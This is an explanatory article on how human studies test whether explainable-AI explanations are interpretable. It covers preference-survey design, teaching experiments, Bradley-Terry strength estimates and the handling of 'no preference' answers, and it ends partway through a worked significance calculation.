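# Preference surveys and teaching experiments as tests of whether explanations are interpretable

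## What the two tests measure

An image classifier is a machine-learning model that takes a photograph and returns a label. Training sets millions of numbers inside the model, but a person who reads them learns almost nothing about why the model labeled one photograph "wolf" and another "husky". Researchers in explainable AI (XAI) therefore build methods that produce explanations. An explanation is anything they show a person to account for a model's output, such as a highlighted image, a set of examples, a rule or a text.

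People who develop explanation methods often claim that the explanations are interpretable, meaning roughly that a person can understand them. Two kinds of human study test this claim. A pairwise preference survey measures opinion by showing people two explanations of the same thing and asking which is better. A teaching experiment measures skill by having people learn a classification task with the help of explanations, then testing them on new cases without the explanations. Both studies produce a number that a paper can report as evidence of interpretability.

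### Four forms of explanation

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) ran one of their experiments on a deliberately flawed classifier for huskies and wolves. They trained it on biased photographs, so that it sorts pictures by the background, snow or grass, rather than the animal. Suppose that it labels pictures with snow as "wolf", and has just mislabelled a husky standing in snow. An explanation of this mistake could take any of four forms.

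A saliency map is an overlay that marks the regions of an image that influenced the output. Here it would highlight the snow but not the dog. Saliency maps are the image version of feature attribution. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes feature attribution as giving every input feature (a pixel, a word, a point in time) a score for how much it contributed to the prediction. A saliency map shows where the evidence is but not what it is. Colin and colleagues point out that a highlighted ear doesn't show whether the classifier responds to a pointed ear or a round one.

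A counterfactual explanation shows how the input would have to change for the model to give a different output. For the husky, it could be the same photograph with grass in place of snow, now labelled "husky". Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, count a counterfactual as valid only if the model's output changes. The methods that generate counterfactuals generally look for a small change to the input.

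Explanations by example show the viewer other pictures, such as the training photographs most similar to the husky in snow, or a few prototypes, which are pictures that stand for a whole class. The viewer has to work out the pattern, which an attentive viewer can do if all the pictures show wolves on snow.

A rule or a text states the pattern explicitly, as in "if there is snow on the ground, the output is wolf". *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) studied decision sets, which are lists of such if-then rules. The reader finds the rule that fits the case and reads off the output. Writing a rule requires words for its features, which are easy to find for snow and harder to find for the curve of a leaf vein.

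### A survey question and a teaching session

In a survey question about the husky, the participant might see the photograph, the output "wolf", and two saliency maps side by side. Map A marks the snow, and map B marks the animal's muzzle and ears. The participant answers the question "Which explanation is better?" by choosing a map. This is a forced choice unless the researchers also offer an undecided answer such as "no preference". After many such pairs, they report the share of answers that went to each explanation method. Someone who knows dogs might well choose map B, since a person would look at the muzzle and ears, but only map A shows what this classifier relied on.

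A teaching session works better with categories that participants cannot already tell apart. *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations* (Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues, 2018) illustrates its session with two butterflies, the viceroy, which has a dark band on its wings, and the queen, which has white spots. For each of, say, twenty photographs, the participant guesses the butterfly's name, then sees the correct name and a heatmap over the band or the spots. The participant then names the butterflies in twenty new photographs, without seeing the correct names or heatmaps, and the score is the share named correctly. A control group sees the same photographs and names but no heatmaps. The difference between the two groups' average scores estimates the heatmaps' effect.

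Papers on such experiments use the term "machine teaching" in two ways. In the older use, an algorithm chooses the lessons. It has a pool of labelled images, a budget of *b* lessons, and a mathematical model of the learner. Mac Aodha and colleagues start from a learner model named STRICT, in which the learner holds one hypothesis at a time about what separates the classes. She keeps the hypothesis while the labels agree with it. When a label contradicts it she switches at random to another, and hypotheses that have already failed on earlier images are less likely to come up. The algorithm then looks for the set *T* of at most *b* images that maximises

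R(T) = expected error before teaching − expected error after seeing T,

adding one image at a time and always taking the one that lowers the expected error most. No explanation need appear anywhere. The learner sees pictures and labels, and all the skill goes into picking them.

In the other use, the explanations of a trained model are the lesson, as with the butterfly heatmaps. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, write down what success means for this purpose:

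M(ξ) = E[φ(H⁺)], where H⁺ = Teach(H | AI, ξ).

*H* is a person, *ξ* is the explanation, *H⁺* is the same person after the lesson, and *φ* is that person's score on a later task done alone. *E* averages over people and AI systems. The formula does not include whether the person enjoyed the explanation or could predict the AI's output.

Mac Aodha and colleagues combine the two uses. Their system shows heatmaps as feedback and also gives priority to teaching images whose heatmaps are easy to read, as estimated by how concentrated the highlighting is. If learners do better with such a system, the gain could come from the heatmaps or from the choice of images. Finding out which requires separate control groups.

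### Four meanings of "interpretable"

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain a system's workings to people in terms they understand. This definition doesn't specify what counts as understanding, and human studies have measured at least four different things as interpretability.

| Meaning | What the participant does, in the husky example | Study that measures it |
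|---|---|---|
| Liking the explanation | Says which of two maps is better | Pairwise preference survey |
| Feeling that one understands | Rates the statement "I understand how the AI works" | Rating questions, which researchers can add to any study |
| Being able to do the task | Tells huskies from wolves in new photographs | Teaching experiment |
| Being able to predict the model | Says which label the classifier will give, right or wrong | Simulation test |

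A simulation test resembles a teaching experiment, except that answers are scored against the model's outputs instead of the true labels. The instructions in *VisionLogic* (2025) tell participants to focus on the AI's behaviour rather than on what they themselves think is correct. Colin and colleagues chose photographs so that the classifier got half of them wrong. A person who could tell every husky from every wolf, and who answered on that basis alone, would match the classifier only half the time. A good score in a teaching experiment is therefore not evidence that anyone has understood the model, unless the model is always right.

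People can also feel that they understand an AI without being able to predict its output. Baer and colleagues showed 200 people curves with a highlighted region, told them an AI had used that region to sort the curves into two classes, and asked them to predict the class. There was no real AI. The researchers had built a small peak or valley into each curve to determine its class, so they could control exactly how much of the relevant part the highlight covered. When it covered only 55% of that part, participants were right 52.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, yet 37% agreed that they understood how the AI works. With a perfectly placed highlight, accuracy rose to 69% and agreement to 59%. Participants' sense of understanding did follow the quality of the explanations, but much less closely than their accuracy did.

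Studies can collect these measures separately in a single session. Lage and colleagues recorded accuracy, response time and satisfaction, and asked for the satisfaction rating after each answer but before telling participants whether they were right. Otherwise, participants might have rated an explanation by their own success. *HIVE* (2021), a framework for testing visual explanations, relies mainly on behavioural tasks and asks subjective questions afterwards. One question asks how accurate a model without explanations would have to be for the participant to choose it over a model with them. The answer roughly measures how much accuracy the participant would give up to have explanations.

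Even when a preference survey offers only two options, what it measures depends on how the question is worded. It measures liking only if it asks about liking, and "which is better?" leaves each participant to decide what "better" means. In *Interactivity x Explainability* (2025), a study of explanations for bird images, participants ranked ways of presenting an explanation twice, once for general preference and once for learning about a new bird species, with ties allowed. A person can reasonably give different answers to the two. *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching* (2021) reports a test of "subjective preference" with 74 participants in the analysis, but participants were asked which of two pairs of example images had influenced the AI's classification more, which is a question of fact about the model.

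Some XAI researchers also care about team performance, which is how well a person and a model do together with the model's help still on the screen. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) describes a scheme by Chromik and Schuessler with three levels of evaluation: satisfaction, comprehension and team performance. Neither the survey nor the teaching experiment measures team performance.

### People, tasks and computed scores

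Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by how close they come to real use. Application-grounded evaluation has real users do real tasks, such as doctors diagnosing patients. Human-grounded evaluation uses simpler tasks that keep the essence of the application, usually with lay people, who are cheaper and easier to recruit. Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people and relies on a formula as a proxy for the quality of the explanation.

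Doshi-Velez and Kim put the pairwise survey in their human-grounded group under the name "binary forced choice", and describe it as a quantitative version of a basic face-validity test, which checks whether an explanation looks right. Prediction of the model's output is in the same group. A teaching experiment can be human-grounded or application-grounded, depending on its purpose. It is human-grounded if crowd workers learn to classify butterflies so that researchers can compare kinds of heatmap. It is application-grounded if teaching is the actual purpose, as in Doshi-Velez and Kim's example of a homework-hint system that researchers judge by whether students do better on a later test. Their main advice is that the claim should match the evaluation. By that standard, a butterfly experiment with crowd workers supports a claim about a format of explanation, but a claim about radiologists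 would require an experiment with radiologists.

Most XAI work in computer science, according to Baer and colleagues, relies on computed scores and has no participants. These scores most often measure faithfulness, also called correctness, which is how closely an explanation reflects what drives the model. One standard method covers up the pixels that a saliency map ranks highest and treats a large fall in the classifier's confidence as a sign that the map is faithful. Doshi-Velez and Kim accept evaluation without people when earlier human experiments have already validated the type of model, when a method is still immature, or when human experiments would be unethical. Researchers tend to skip the first condition. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) lists confusing an explanation's faithfulness with its usefulness as a common mistake.

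The experiment with the curves shows why the mistake matters, because the researchers knew exactly how correct each explanation was. Lowering correctness from 100% to 70% reduced participants' accuracy by about 15 percentage points, so correctness matters. But the further drop from 70% to 55% made no meaningful difference, and the comparison between 100% and 85% was inconclusive. Of the 51 people who received fully correct explanations, only 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly. The task was artificial and the highlighting covered one simple region, so the exact percentages will not carry over to other explanations, but the experiment does show that most people can still predict poorly when the explanations are fully correct.

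Studies with real explanation methods have found similar results. Colin and colleagues tested six kinds of saliency map on 1,150 people in 2021 and found that faithfulness scores poorly predicted how much the maps helped people anticipate the classifier's output. In the two tasks where maps helped at all, the least helpful methods had some of the highest faithfulness scores. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) found that automatic scores for such maps correlated poorly with the performance of people and models working together. The classifiers in both studies are now old, but recent work has not shown that the scores predict usefulness any better.

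Liedeker and colleagues compared seven computed scores for counterfactuals with ratings from 167 people, who judged 85 explanations for qualities such as plausibility and sufficient detail. Across all the explanations, only one score correlated significantly with the combined rating, and the correlation was modest (r = 0.31). People gave better ratings to mushroom counterfactuals with fewer and smaller changes, but seemed to want fuller ones for obesity levels. With 25 or 30 explanations per dataset, the study could reliably detect only large effects. Because its ratings are opinions, it bears on whether the scores can replace a survey but does not directly test whether people understood.

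Computed scores are still useful. In the husky survey, a participant who chose map B would be choosing an explanation that misdescribes the classifier, and the survey's results would not reveal this. A faithfulness score could, because it compares the map with the model, which a participant looking at two maps usually cannot do.

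## Setting up a pairwise preference survey

A preference survey tests a claim about people's opinions, and the claim determines most of the design. A survey can test the claim that "people without training in machine learning prefer example images to heatmaps for everyday photographs" because it specifies the people, the explanations and the kind of input. The claim that "our explanations are interpretable" is too vague to turn into a survey question because it leaves all three unspecified.

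Three studies show how researchers have designed surveys to test a claim. Jeyakumar, Noor and colleagues (2020), in *How Can I Explain This to You?*, had 455 people compare six explanation methods on photographs, short texts, sound recordings and heartbeat traces. Barua, Widmer and Hitzler (2024), in *Concept Induction using LLMs*, compared lists of seven concepts that describe how one group of photographs differs from another. The lists came from people, the language model GPT-4, and ECII, a rule-based program that takes concepts from Wikipedia's category hierarchy. Ramon, Vermeire and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Consumer Preferences for Explanations Generated by XAI Algorithms*, studied which explanations people want for an online advert or a loan decision. The AI systems in these surveys are now old, but the survey procedure doesn't depend on them.

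### The question and the screen

The question should match the claim being tested, because the answers depend on the wording. In the husky survey, respondents might choose the map of the muzzle and ears when asked which is "clearer", but the map of the snow when asked which is "more helpful for predicting the model". Even the second question only collects their opinion about which map is more helpful.

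In *How Can I Explain This to You?* (2020), Jeyakumar and colleagues asked participants which method offered the better explanation of the model's prediction. In the reviews NeurIPS published, one reviewer asked whether the paper defined "better" anywhere, and another argued that the answers show only which explanations people agree with most. The paper includes an example similar to the husky maps, in which a method highlights the sky around an aeroplane and not the aeroplane.

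Barua and colleagues asked a narrower question. Participants saw two groups of photographs, A and B, and chose the list of concepts that "better represents" what group A has and group B lacks. Their choices support a claim about how accurately the lists describe the photographs, but the paper also concludes that GPT-4's concepts are more comprehensible than ECII's, which the survey didn't ask about. For a group of beauty salons, GPT-4's list included "Public Transport", which is easy to understand but has nothing to do with the photographs. Participants chose ECII's list in that comparison by 66 votes to 22.

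A survey can also ask people to answer as someone else. Because not every scenario was relevant to every participant, Ramon and colleagues described a fictional consumer, such as Vero, who sees a fashion advert, and asked participants which explanation they would prefer if they were Vero. The researchers acknowledge that the answers therefore mix participants' own preferences with their guesses about other people's.

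Participants need to see the input and the model's output alongside the two explanations. Adding the correct label changes the task, since people may mark down an explanation because the model was wrong. Jeyakumar and colleagues left the correct label out for photographs, text and sound. They showed it for heartbeat recordings, which most people cannot read, and asked participants whether the model had been right. A reviewer objected that this measured the model's accuracy more than the explanation's usefulness, and two reviewers doubted that lay people's preferences about heartbeat explanations meant much.

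The way an explanation is drawn can also affect how many votes it gets. One reviewer wondered whether a method called SHAP would have done better with a sharper overlay, or the heatmaps with fewer colours. Researchers can reduce this effect by giving all the explanations the same size, colours and amount of text where the methods allow it. They also have to decide whether to name the method or author behind each explanation, which affects the answers too.

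### Cases, sides and catch trials

Researchers should draw the cases at random, because a hand-picked set can reverse the result. In the survey by Barua and colleagues, the human lists beat GPT-4's overall, but GPT-4 won in 8 of the 45 image sets. It won by 63 to 21 for bakeries, and lost to ECII by 79 to 11 for hotel rooms. Jeyakumar and colleagues drew both the inputs and the pairs of methods at random. They also found that two of their methods, LIME and Anchor, could produce a different explanation each time they ran on the same input. With such methods, researchers need to decide beforehand which run participants will see, so that they can't keep running the method until the explanation looks good.

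Each question should randomise which explanation appears on the left and which on the right. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) describes an experiment by Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, and nobody mentioned position as a reason. Randomising the sides stops such a habit from favouring one method, but the habit still pulls the result towards 50%. Suppose 80% of people who look at the explanations prefer A, but in a fifth of the answers people just pick a side. A's share then falls to 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 50% = 74%. Ramon and colleagues randomised the sides. Barua and colleagues describe a random order of questions but don't mention randomising the sides.

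Researchers include catch trials, which are questions with obvious answers, to find people who aren't paying attention. Barua and colleagues added five, each pairing a human list with random words. They excluded everyone who failed more than one, which removed 35 of 300 people. Someone who clicks at random has a 6 in 32 chance (19%) of passing. Allowing no failures would cut the chance to 1 in 32, but it would also exclude some honest participants who slipped once.

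Jeyakumar and colleagues removed people who answered too fast to have read the questions. Ramon and colleagues described the explanation formats to participants and then gave them a short quiz, which tests comprehension as well as attention. They also fixed the sample size and the grounds for exclusion before collecting any data, so they could not later choose a rule that favoured one format.

All three surveys used forced choices. An undecided option would have separated weak preferences from strong ones, but counting undecided answers brings its own problems.

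The number of people who judge each pair depends on how precise the result for that pair must be. If *n* people each answer once and a share *p* chooses explanation A, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For an even split, this gives ±20 percentage points with 25 people, ±10 with 89 and ±5 with 385. Barua and colleagues aimed for at least 89 people per question to have a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Each participant judged 15 of the 45 image sets, and after exclusions each question had between 83 and 93 answers. That is more than enough to show a preference for the bakeries, but not for a set of bookshops where GPT-4 and the human list split the votes 46 to 45.

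If the claim is about a method in general, adding cases is often more useful than adding judges. Judgments from a thousand people on the same bakery list give a very precise measure of opinion about that list, but almost no evidence about the method's other lists.

### Win rates

Jeyakumar and colleagues collected 4,970 answers. For each method, the table gives the share of its comparisons that it won. A dash means they did not use the method on that kind of input.

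| Method | What the participant sees | Photographs | Text | Sound | Heartbeats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples | The most similar items in the training data | 89.6% | 43.7% | 70.9% | 84.8% |
| Grad-CAM++ | A heatmap of important regions | 50.8% | – | 48.1% | 42.0% |
| LIME | The words or image patches that mattered, estimated from altered copies of the input | 47.7% | 70.4% | – | – |
| Saliency map | The points to which the output is most sensitive | 39.4% | – | 46.1% | 40.4% |
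| Anchor | A part of the input that is enough to fix the output | 38.9% | 25.8% | – | – |
| SHAP | Each feature's contribution for or against the output | 33.7% | 59.9% | 34.7% | 32.8% |

Participants preferred examples in every domain except text, where the task was to label tweets as positive or negative. The most similar training tweets often seemed unrelated to the tweet being labelled, whereas LIME coloured the words by sentiment in a way that matched most readers' intuition. The preference for examples therefore depends on whether the training data contains good ones.

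A method's win rate also depends on its opponents. Grad-CAM++ looks average on photographs, with a win rate of 50.8%, but one of its five opponents was the examples, which won nearly all their comparisons. If Grad-CAM++ won about 10% of its comparisons against the examples, as the other methods did on average, it must have won about 61% against the remaining four. Adding a weak method to the survey would raise every other method's win rate, even if people's preferences among the existing methods stayed the same.

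### The Bradley-Terry model

The Bradley-Terry model deals with this problem by estimating a strength for each explanation that takes its opponents into account. It gives explanation *i* a positive strength *s_i* and assumes that

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j).

The odds that *i* beats *j* are then *s_i* to *s_j*, so an explanation with three times the strength of another should win 75% of the time. Only the ratios matter, so researchers can set one of the strengths to 1.

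For example, in the survey by Barua and colleagues, the 265 remaining participants judged 15 image sets each, which gives 3,975 answers for every comparison. People preferred the human lists to ECII's by 3,282 to 693 and to GPT-4's by 2,762 to 1,213. They preferred GPT-4's lists to ECII's by 2,514 to 1,461.

Set ECII's strength to 1 and use only the two comparisons that involve GPT-4:

- GPT-4's strength is 2,514 / 1,461 = 1.72.
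- The human lists' strength is 1.72 × (2,762 / 1,213) = 3.92.
- The model therefore predicts that the human lists beat ECII's in 3.92 / (3.92 + 1) = 80% of answers.

The observed figure was 83%. In practice, software uses all the comparisons at once to find the strengths that make the observed answers most likely. For these totals, the strengths are about 4.37 for the human lists, 1.81 for GPT-4 and 1 for ECII.

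| Comparison | Observed | Predicted by the joint fit |
|---|---|---|
| Human over ECII | 82.6% | 81.4% |
| Human over GPT-4 | 69.5% | 70.7% |
| GPT-4 over ECII | 63.2% | 64.4% |

The model fits these totals well, but it assumes that a single scale explains every choice, so it cannot represent a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. It also fits some of the separate image sets less well. When the task was to tell bedrooms from parks, the comparisons with GPT-4 imply that the human list should have beaten ECII's 67% of the time, but it won 86%. For libraries and petrol stations, the prediction was 85% and the result was 66%. Some of this is chance, since each comparison had only about 90 answers. But people may also have judged different pairs by different standards, for example by marking one list down for an irrelevant concept and another for being too general. Researchers should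 therefore publish the raw counts for every pair along with the strengths, as Barua and colleagues did.

### Separating form from complexity

A survey that compares a short counterfactual with a long list of reasons cannot show whether people chose an explanation for its form or its length. Ramon and colleagues addressed this problem with conjoint analysis, a market research method that treats an explanation as a product with several attributes and varies them at the same time.

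Their explanations had three attributes. The format was a counterfactual, a ranking of the features that favoured the decision (one-sided), or a ranking that also included features against it (two-sided). The length was three or six features. The features were either specific, such as the name of a website that Vero had visited, or general, such as "fashion". Every question paired a counterfactual with a ranking, and the two explanations also differed in length and in whether their features were specific or general. The combinations varied across questions, so the longer explanation was sometimes the counterfactual and sometimes the ranking. This lets a statistical model estimate a separate value, called a part-worth, for each level of each attribute.

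In the Bradley-Terry model, an explanation's strength is *e* raised to the sum of its part-worths. For adverts, the one-sided ranking had a part-worth of 0.765 and the counterfactual −0.437, a difference of 1.202. With everything else equal, a person with average preferences would choose the ranking 77% of the time (odds of e^1.202, or about 3.3 to 1). Showing six features had a part-worth of 0.324 and showing three had −0.324. If the ranking always had six features and the counterfactual three, the ranking's share would rise to 86%. If the lengths were swapped, it would fall to 64%. A survey that didn't account for length could have produced any of these percentages as its estimate of people's preference for rankings.

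Preferences also changed with the decision. In a second study of 960 people, participants preferred rankings to counterfactuals when a loan had been approved, but showed no significant preference when it had been denied. A counterfactual for a denied loan describes what would have got it approved. Participants preferred general features for adverts and specific ones for loans, and nearly always preferred six features to three.

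Conjoint analysis separates the effects of only those attributes that researchers vary. Unlike the rankings, the counterfactuals also had no graphics or numerical weights and used a double negative. Ramon and colleagues note that any of these differences could partly explain why the counterfactuals were unpopular.

### Repeated answers from one person

Most surveys ask each person many questions, because recruiting another person costs more than asking one more question. But one person's answers are not independent. Someone who likes short lists will tend to choose the shorter list, so fifteen answers from her contain less information about people in general than one answer each from fifteen people.

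A standard formula shows how much this can matter. If each person gives *m* answers and any two answers from the same person have correlation *ρ*, then *N* answers are worth about

N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. In the survey by Barua and colleagues, *N* is 3,975 and *m* is 15 for each comparison. A modest correlation of 0.1, chosen here only as an illustration, would reduce the 3,975 answers to the equivalent of about 1,660 and widen the margin of error by half.

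Jeyakumar and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals for their win rates, such as ±4.5 points for Grad-CAM++ on photographs. They calculated them with the bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the data to see how much the result varies. The widths of the intervals imply about 4,970 independent answers, which is the number they collected. They therefore seem to have treated every answer as if it came from a different person, although the average participant gave eleven. With wider intervals, the examples would still lead on photographs, but Grad-CAM++ and LIME, whose intervals already overlap, would be even harder to tell apart.

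One remedy is to resample people in the bootstrap, keeping each person's answers together. Another is a hierarchical model, which Ramon and colleagues used. It estimates part-worths for each person and treats them as draws from a wider population. Cases need similar care, because anything peculiar to the bakery photographs can affect all the answers about them. Barua and colleagues calculated strengths for each image set and then compared them across the 45 sets. This accounts for differences between sets, but not for each person having judged 15 of them.

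### Checking the reasons people give

Wu's experiment gives reason for caution about participants' explanations of their choices, which researchers often collect to confirm that people chose for sensible reasons. Fifty people each completed 20 trials, picking the better of two AI answers to a prompt in each. On some trials, the next page showed only the chosen answer and asked for a justification. On four trials, this page secretly showed the rejected answer under a heading that presented it as the participant's choice.

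Participants pointed out the swap in only 18 of 200 cases, or 9%. The written reasons in the other 182 cases fell into three groups. In 42, people praised something found only in the answer they had rejected. In 69, the reason fitted the answer they had originally chosen, so they remembered something about it even though they didn't object. The remaining 71 reasons, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to match to either answer.

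The participants judged AI answers, not explanations of a model, and many of the pairs may have been close. Their choices agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The justification page also hid the other answer, which made a swap harder to notice. People with strong preferences between two explanations might well notice more swaps. Language models sorted the written reasons, with some manual checking, so the group sizes are approximate.

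Still, a fluent reason is weak evidence that a participant had that reason when choosing. A more direct check is to show some pairs again later with the sides reversed and count how often people make the same choice. An open question at the end is also useful, because in Wu's experiment nine people who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation when asked afterwards.

The swaps also suggest that answers cluster by person. If every swap had the same 91% chance of going unnoticed, about 34 of the 50 people would have missed all four. The actual number was 39. With so few people the gap could be chance, but it is also consistent with some people being more alert than others.

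### When to rate explanations separately

A side-by-side comparison is fair only if both explanations explain the same thing and participants can judge both from what is on the screen. La Rosa and Gilpin (2025), in *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment*, dropped the format because their survey could not meet both conditions. They explained individual neurons, the small units inside an image classifier, using logical formulas such as "(cat and white) or dog" to describe the parts of images to which each neuron responds.

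One of the classifiers identified bird species, but one of the three explanation methods needed photographs in which people had already outlined and named every object. No suitable outlines were available for the bird photographs, so the researchers ran that method on photographs of everyday scenes, where it produced concepts such as "pool table" and "car". These explanations would have looked absurd next to bird photographs, and participants would have rejected them even if they worked well for the scenes. Showing the bird and scene photographs together would probably have confused people.

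La Rosa and Gilpin had participants rate explanations one at a time. They recruited 100 people, excluded three who finished suspiciously fast, and gave each person 30 questions from a pool of 120. On a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all), participants rated how many of an explanation's concepts appeared in the highlighted parts of the images, how many had the right level of detail, and how many were relevant to the classifier's task. For the bird classifier, the researchers' own method scored 4.30 on relevance, compared with 1.51 for the method that used everyday scenes and 2.59 for the third method.

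Because participants rated the explanations separately, the survey did not rank the methods directly, and its scores were too high for overly general explanations. The third method's explanation was often just "bird", even when the highlighted region was only a head or a wing. It still scored 3.22 for level of detail, almost the same as the 3.27 for the researchers' own method. With only one concept to count, participants effectively had to choose between "none" and "all", and they tended to be generous. Many had also never seen a more specific explanation that would have made "bird" look too general. A side-by-side comparison of these two methods, which both used the bird photographs, would have shown them such an explanation.

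## Offering and counting undecided answers

Suppose that 65% of the answers in a forced-choice survey favour saliency map A over map B. This could mean that 65% of people prefer A and 35% prefer B. It could also mean that only 30% prefer A, nobody prefers B, and the other 70% have no preference and pick at random. Offering a "no preference" answer should help distinguish these cases, although many people who have no preference still pick a map.

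### Reasons for an undecided answer

A participant in the husky survey could answer "no preference" for several reasons, and researchers need different checks to tell them apart.

| Reason for the answer | How to check for it |
|---|---|
| She sees no difference between the maps | Ask whether they look the same or different |
| She sees a difference but likes both equally | Ask whether they are equally good or equally bad |
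| She understands neither map | Ask what the highlighted area means |
| She wants to finish quickly | Look at catch trials and answer times, or repeat the pair |

People may be undecided because they see no difference between the two maps, in which case the choice of method hardly matters to them. They may also be undecided because they understand neither map, which counts against the claim that either method is interpretable.

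Lam, King and colleagues (2015), in *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing*, used a follow-up question to separate some of these reasons. They gave 100 consumers fruit drinks with 7% or 8% sucrose, and potato chips with full or reduced salt. In two of their three test designs, anyone who reported no preference then had to try to tell the samples apart. In the preliminary results, some of these people could and some couldn't, so reporting no preference did not always mean that someone couldn't tell the difference. The follow-up also has weaknesses. According to *Assessing the Bias of Preference, Detection, and Identification Measures of Discrimination Ability*, asking which product people prefer and asking whether two products are the same are separate tasks, each with its own biases.

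Economists distinguish indifference, where either option would do, from indecisiveness, where a person cannot rank the options. Gerasimou (2021) tried to separate the two in a laboratory experiment by letting participants select more than one option from a menu. Only some participants had to choose something. In a survey of explanations, "both are equally good" would express indifference and "I can't compare them" indecisiveness, but "no preference" could mean either.

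Repeated pairs help detect guessing, since someone who picks at random will contradict herself about half the time. An article in the market research magazine Quirk's recommends removing people with inconsistent preferences, and reports that 60–80% of respondents often cannot tell the products apart. But consistency can mislead, since Lam and colleagues found that even people who were consistent within one test were inconsistent across different kinds of test.

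### For and against forced choice

Forced choice keeps the analysis simple because every answer counts for one option. Participants also can't click "no preference" to avoid the effort of comparing, and those with a slight leaning have to reveal it. However, the answers don't distinguish a guess from a firm preference. McElfresh, Chan and colleagues point out in *Indecision Modeling* that techniques for learning people's preferences often assume that people are willing to choose.

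Product testers have gradually moved towards offering "no preference" as an answer. ASTM, which publishes technical standards, has a guide for companies that want to advertise a product as preferred. In *Historical Developments in the ASTM Guide for Sensory Claim Substantiation*, Castura (2018) describes how the guide's 1998 edition had interviewers ask a forced-choice question but accept "no preference" from people who said they had none. The 2016 edition puts the option on the ballot. Both editions redistribute the undecided answers so that a simple two-way test still applies, and Castura questions the assumptions behind this step.

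A preference survey with an undecided option still misses some of what forced choice misses. ASTM's *Standard Test Method for Paired Preference Test* allows either format, but warns that the test does not directly measure how strong a preference is or whether people perceive the samples as different. For example, someone who slightly prefers map A gives the same answer as someone who finds map B useless.

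In a knowledge test, a "Don't know" option keeps lucky guesses from counting as knowledge. The pre-test for SCOUT, a method for visual explanations, included one. A preference survey has no correct answers to guess, so it needs another way to find out how people respond when they have no preference.

### Preferences between identical samples

Food researchers use placebo pairs, which are two samples of the same product presented as if they might differ. In *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not* (Jeon, Kim and colleagues, 2003), over 2,000 consumers took preference tests with these pairs. When the answer sheet for potato chips included one "no preference" option, only about 30% of people chose it, and the rest reported a preference between two samples of the same chips. Moving the option to first, second or third place on the sheet made no significant difference.

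Later studies found the same tendency with other products. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, tested chips, orange juice and cookies, and most consumers reported false preferences. Hasegawa, Ishii and colleagues (2019), in *Biases in paired preference tests*, compared American and Japanese answers about grapefruit juice. When the juices were identical, 24% of the American answers were "no preference", compared with 9% of the Japanese ones.

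The number of undecided options also affects how many people choose one. When Jeon and colleagues offered two or three versions of "no preference" instead of one, the share of undecided answers rose to as much as 60%. A survey that lists "equally good", "equally bad" and "cannot tell" beside the two explanations may therefore get more undecided answers just because the list is longer. A survey can avoid this by offering a single undecided option and asking those who choose it a follow-up question.

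In another format, people rate each sample separately, and researchers infer that they prefer the one they rated higher. Kim and colleagues found slightly fewer false preferences this way. A six-point scale produced the fewest, and they attribute this to its having fewer categories. Two samples are more likely to get the same rating on a short scale, so some of the improvement follows from the number of categories alone.

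False preferences may arise because the question "Which do you prefer?" suggests that there is something to prefer. Researchers call this a hidden demand characteristic. In *Paired Preference Tests with Reversed Hidden Demand Characteristics*, Xia, RiveraQuintero and colleagues (2014) wrote instructions and questions that suggested the opposite. With ordinary instructions, only about 20–35% of consumers typically report no preference in a placebo pair. With the new ones, 80–90% did. Much of the false preference therefore comes from the test situation, although instructions that strong might also lead people to hide weak but real preferences.

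*Paired Preference Tests* (Sung, Lee and colleagues, 2011) describes two uses for placebo pairs. The first is screening, which removes people who avoid the undecided option, but at the usual pass rates a researcher who wants 200 suitable participants has to recruit between about 570 and 1,000. Asking about buying instead of liking reduced the proportion of people removed for chips, milk and orange juice. The second use keeps everyone and compares the answers for the real pair with those for the placebo pair.

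People comparing explanations may also report preferences they don't have, and the number who do so will depend on the wording, the answer options and the population. The percentages from the chip comparisons don't apply to explanations, because two chips from one bag taste slightly different and a taster has to remember the first while eating the second. Two copies of a saliency map side by side are visibly identical, so participants would probably notice and might suspect a trick.

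A more believable placebo would be two explanations from the same method, such as two runs of LIME on one input. Some people might prefer one run to the other, but if the researchers assign the labels A and B at random, people should choose each label equally often on average. The share of undecided answers would show how people respond to ordinary variation within a method.

### Counting the same 200 answers in different ways

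Suppose 200 people each compare explanations A and B once. Ninety choose A, 60 choose B and 50 answer "no preference". *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists three common ways to treat ties: dropping them, giving each side half a win, and giving each side a full win. Researchers can also keep the undecided answers as a separate category.

| Treatment of the 50 undecided answers | Count for A | Count for B | A's share |
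|---|---|---|---|
| Drop them | 90 | 60 | 60% |
| Split them evenly | 115 | 85 | 57.5% |
| Count each as a win for both | 140 | 110 | 56% |
| Keep them separate | 90 | 60 | 45% |

Each share is correct if the report specifies what it is a share of. "60% preferred A" is false if readers take it to mean 60% of all participants when the percentage excludes undecided answers.

The choice of treatment also affects the significance test. Among the 150 people who chose a side, the difference from an even split is

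z = (90 − 60) / √(90 + 60) ≈ 2.45.

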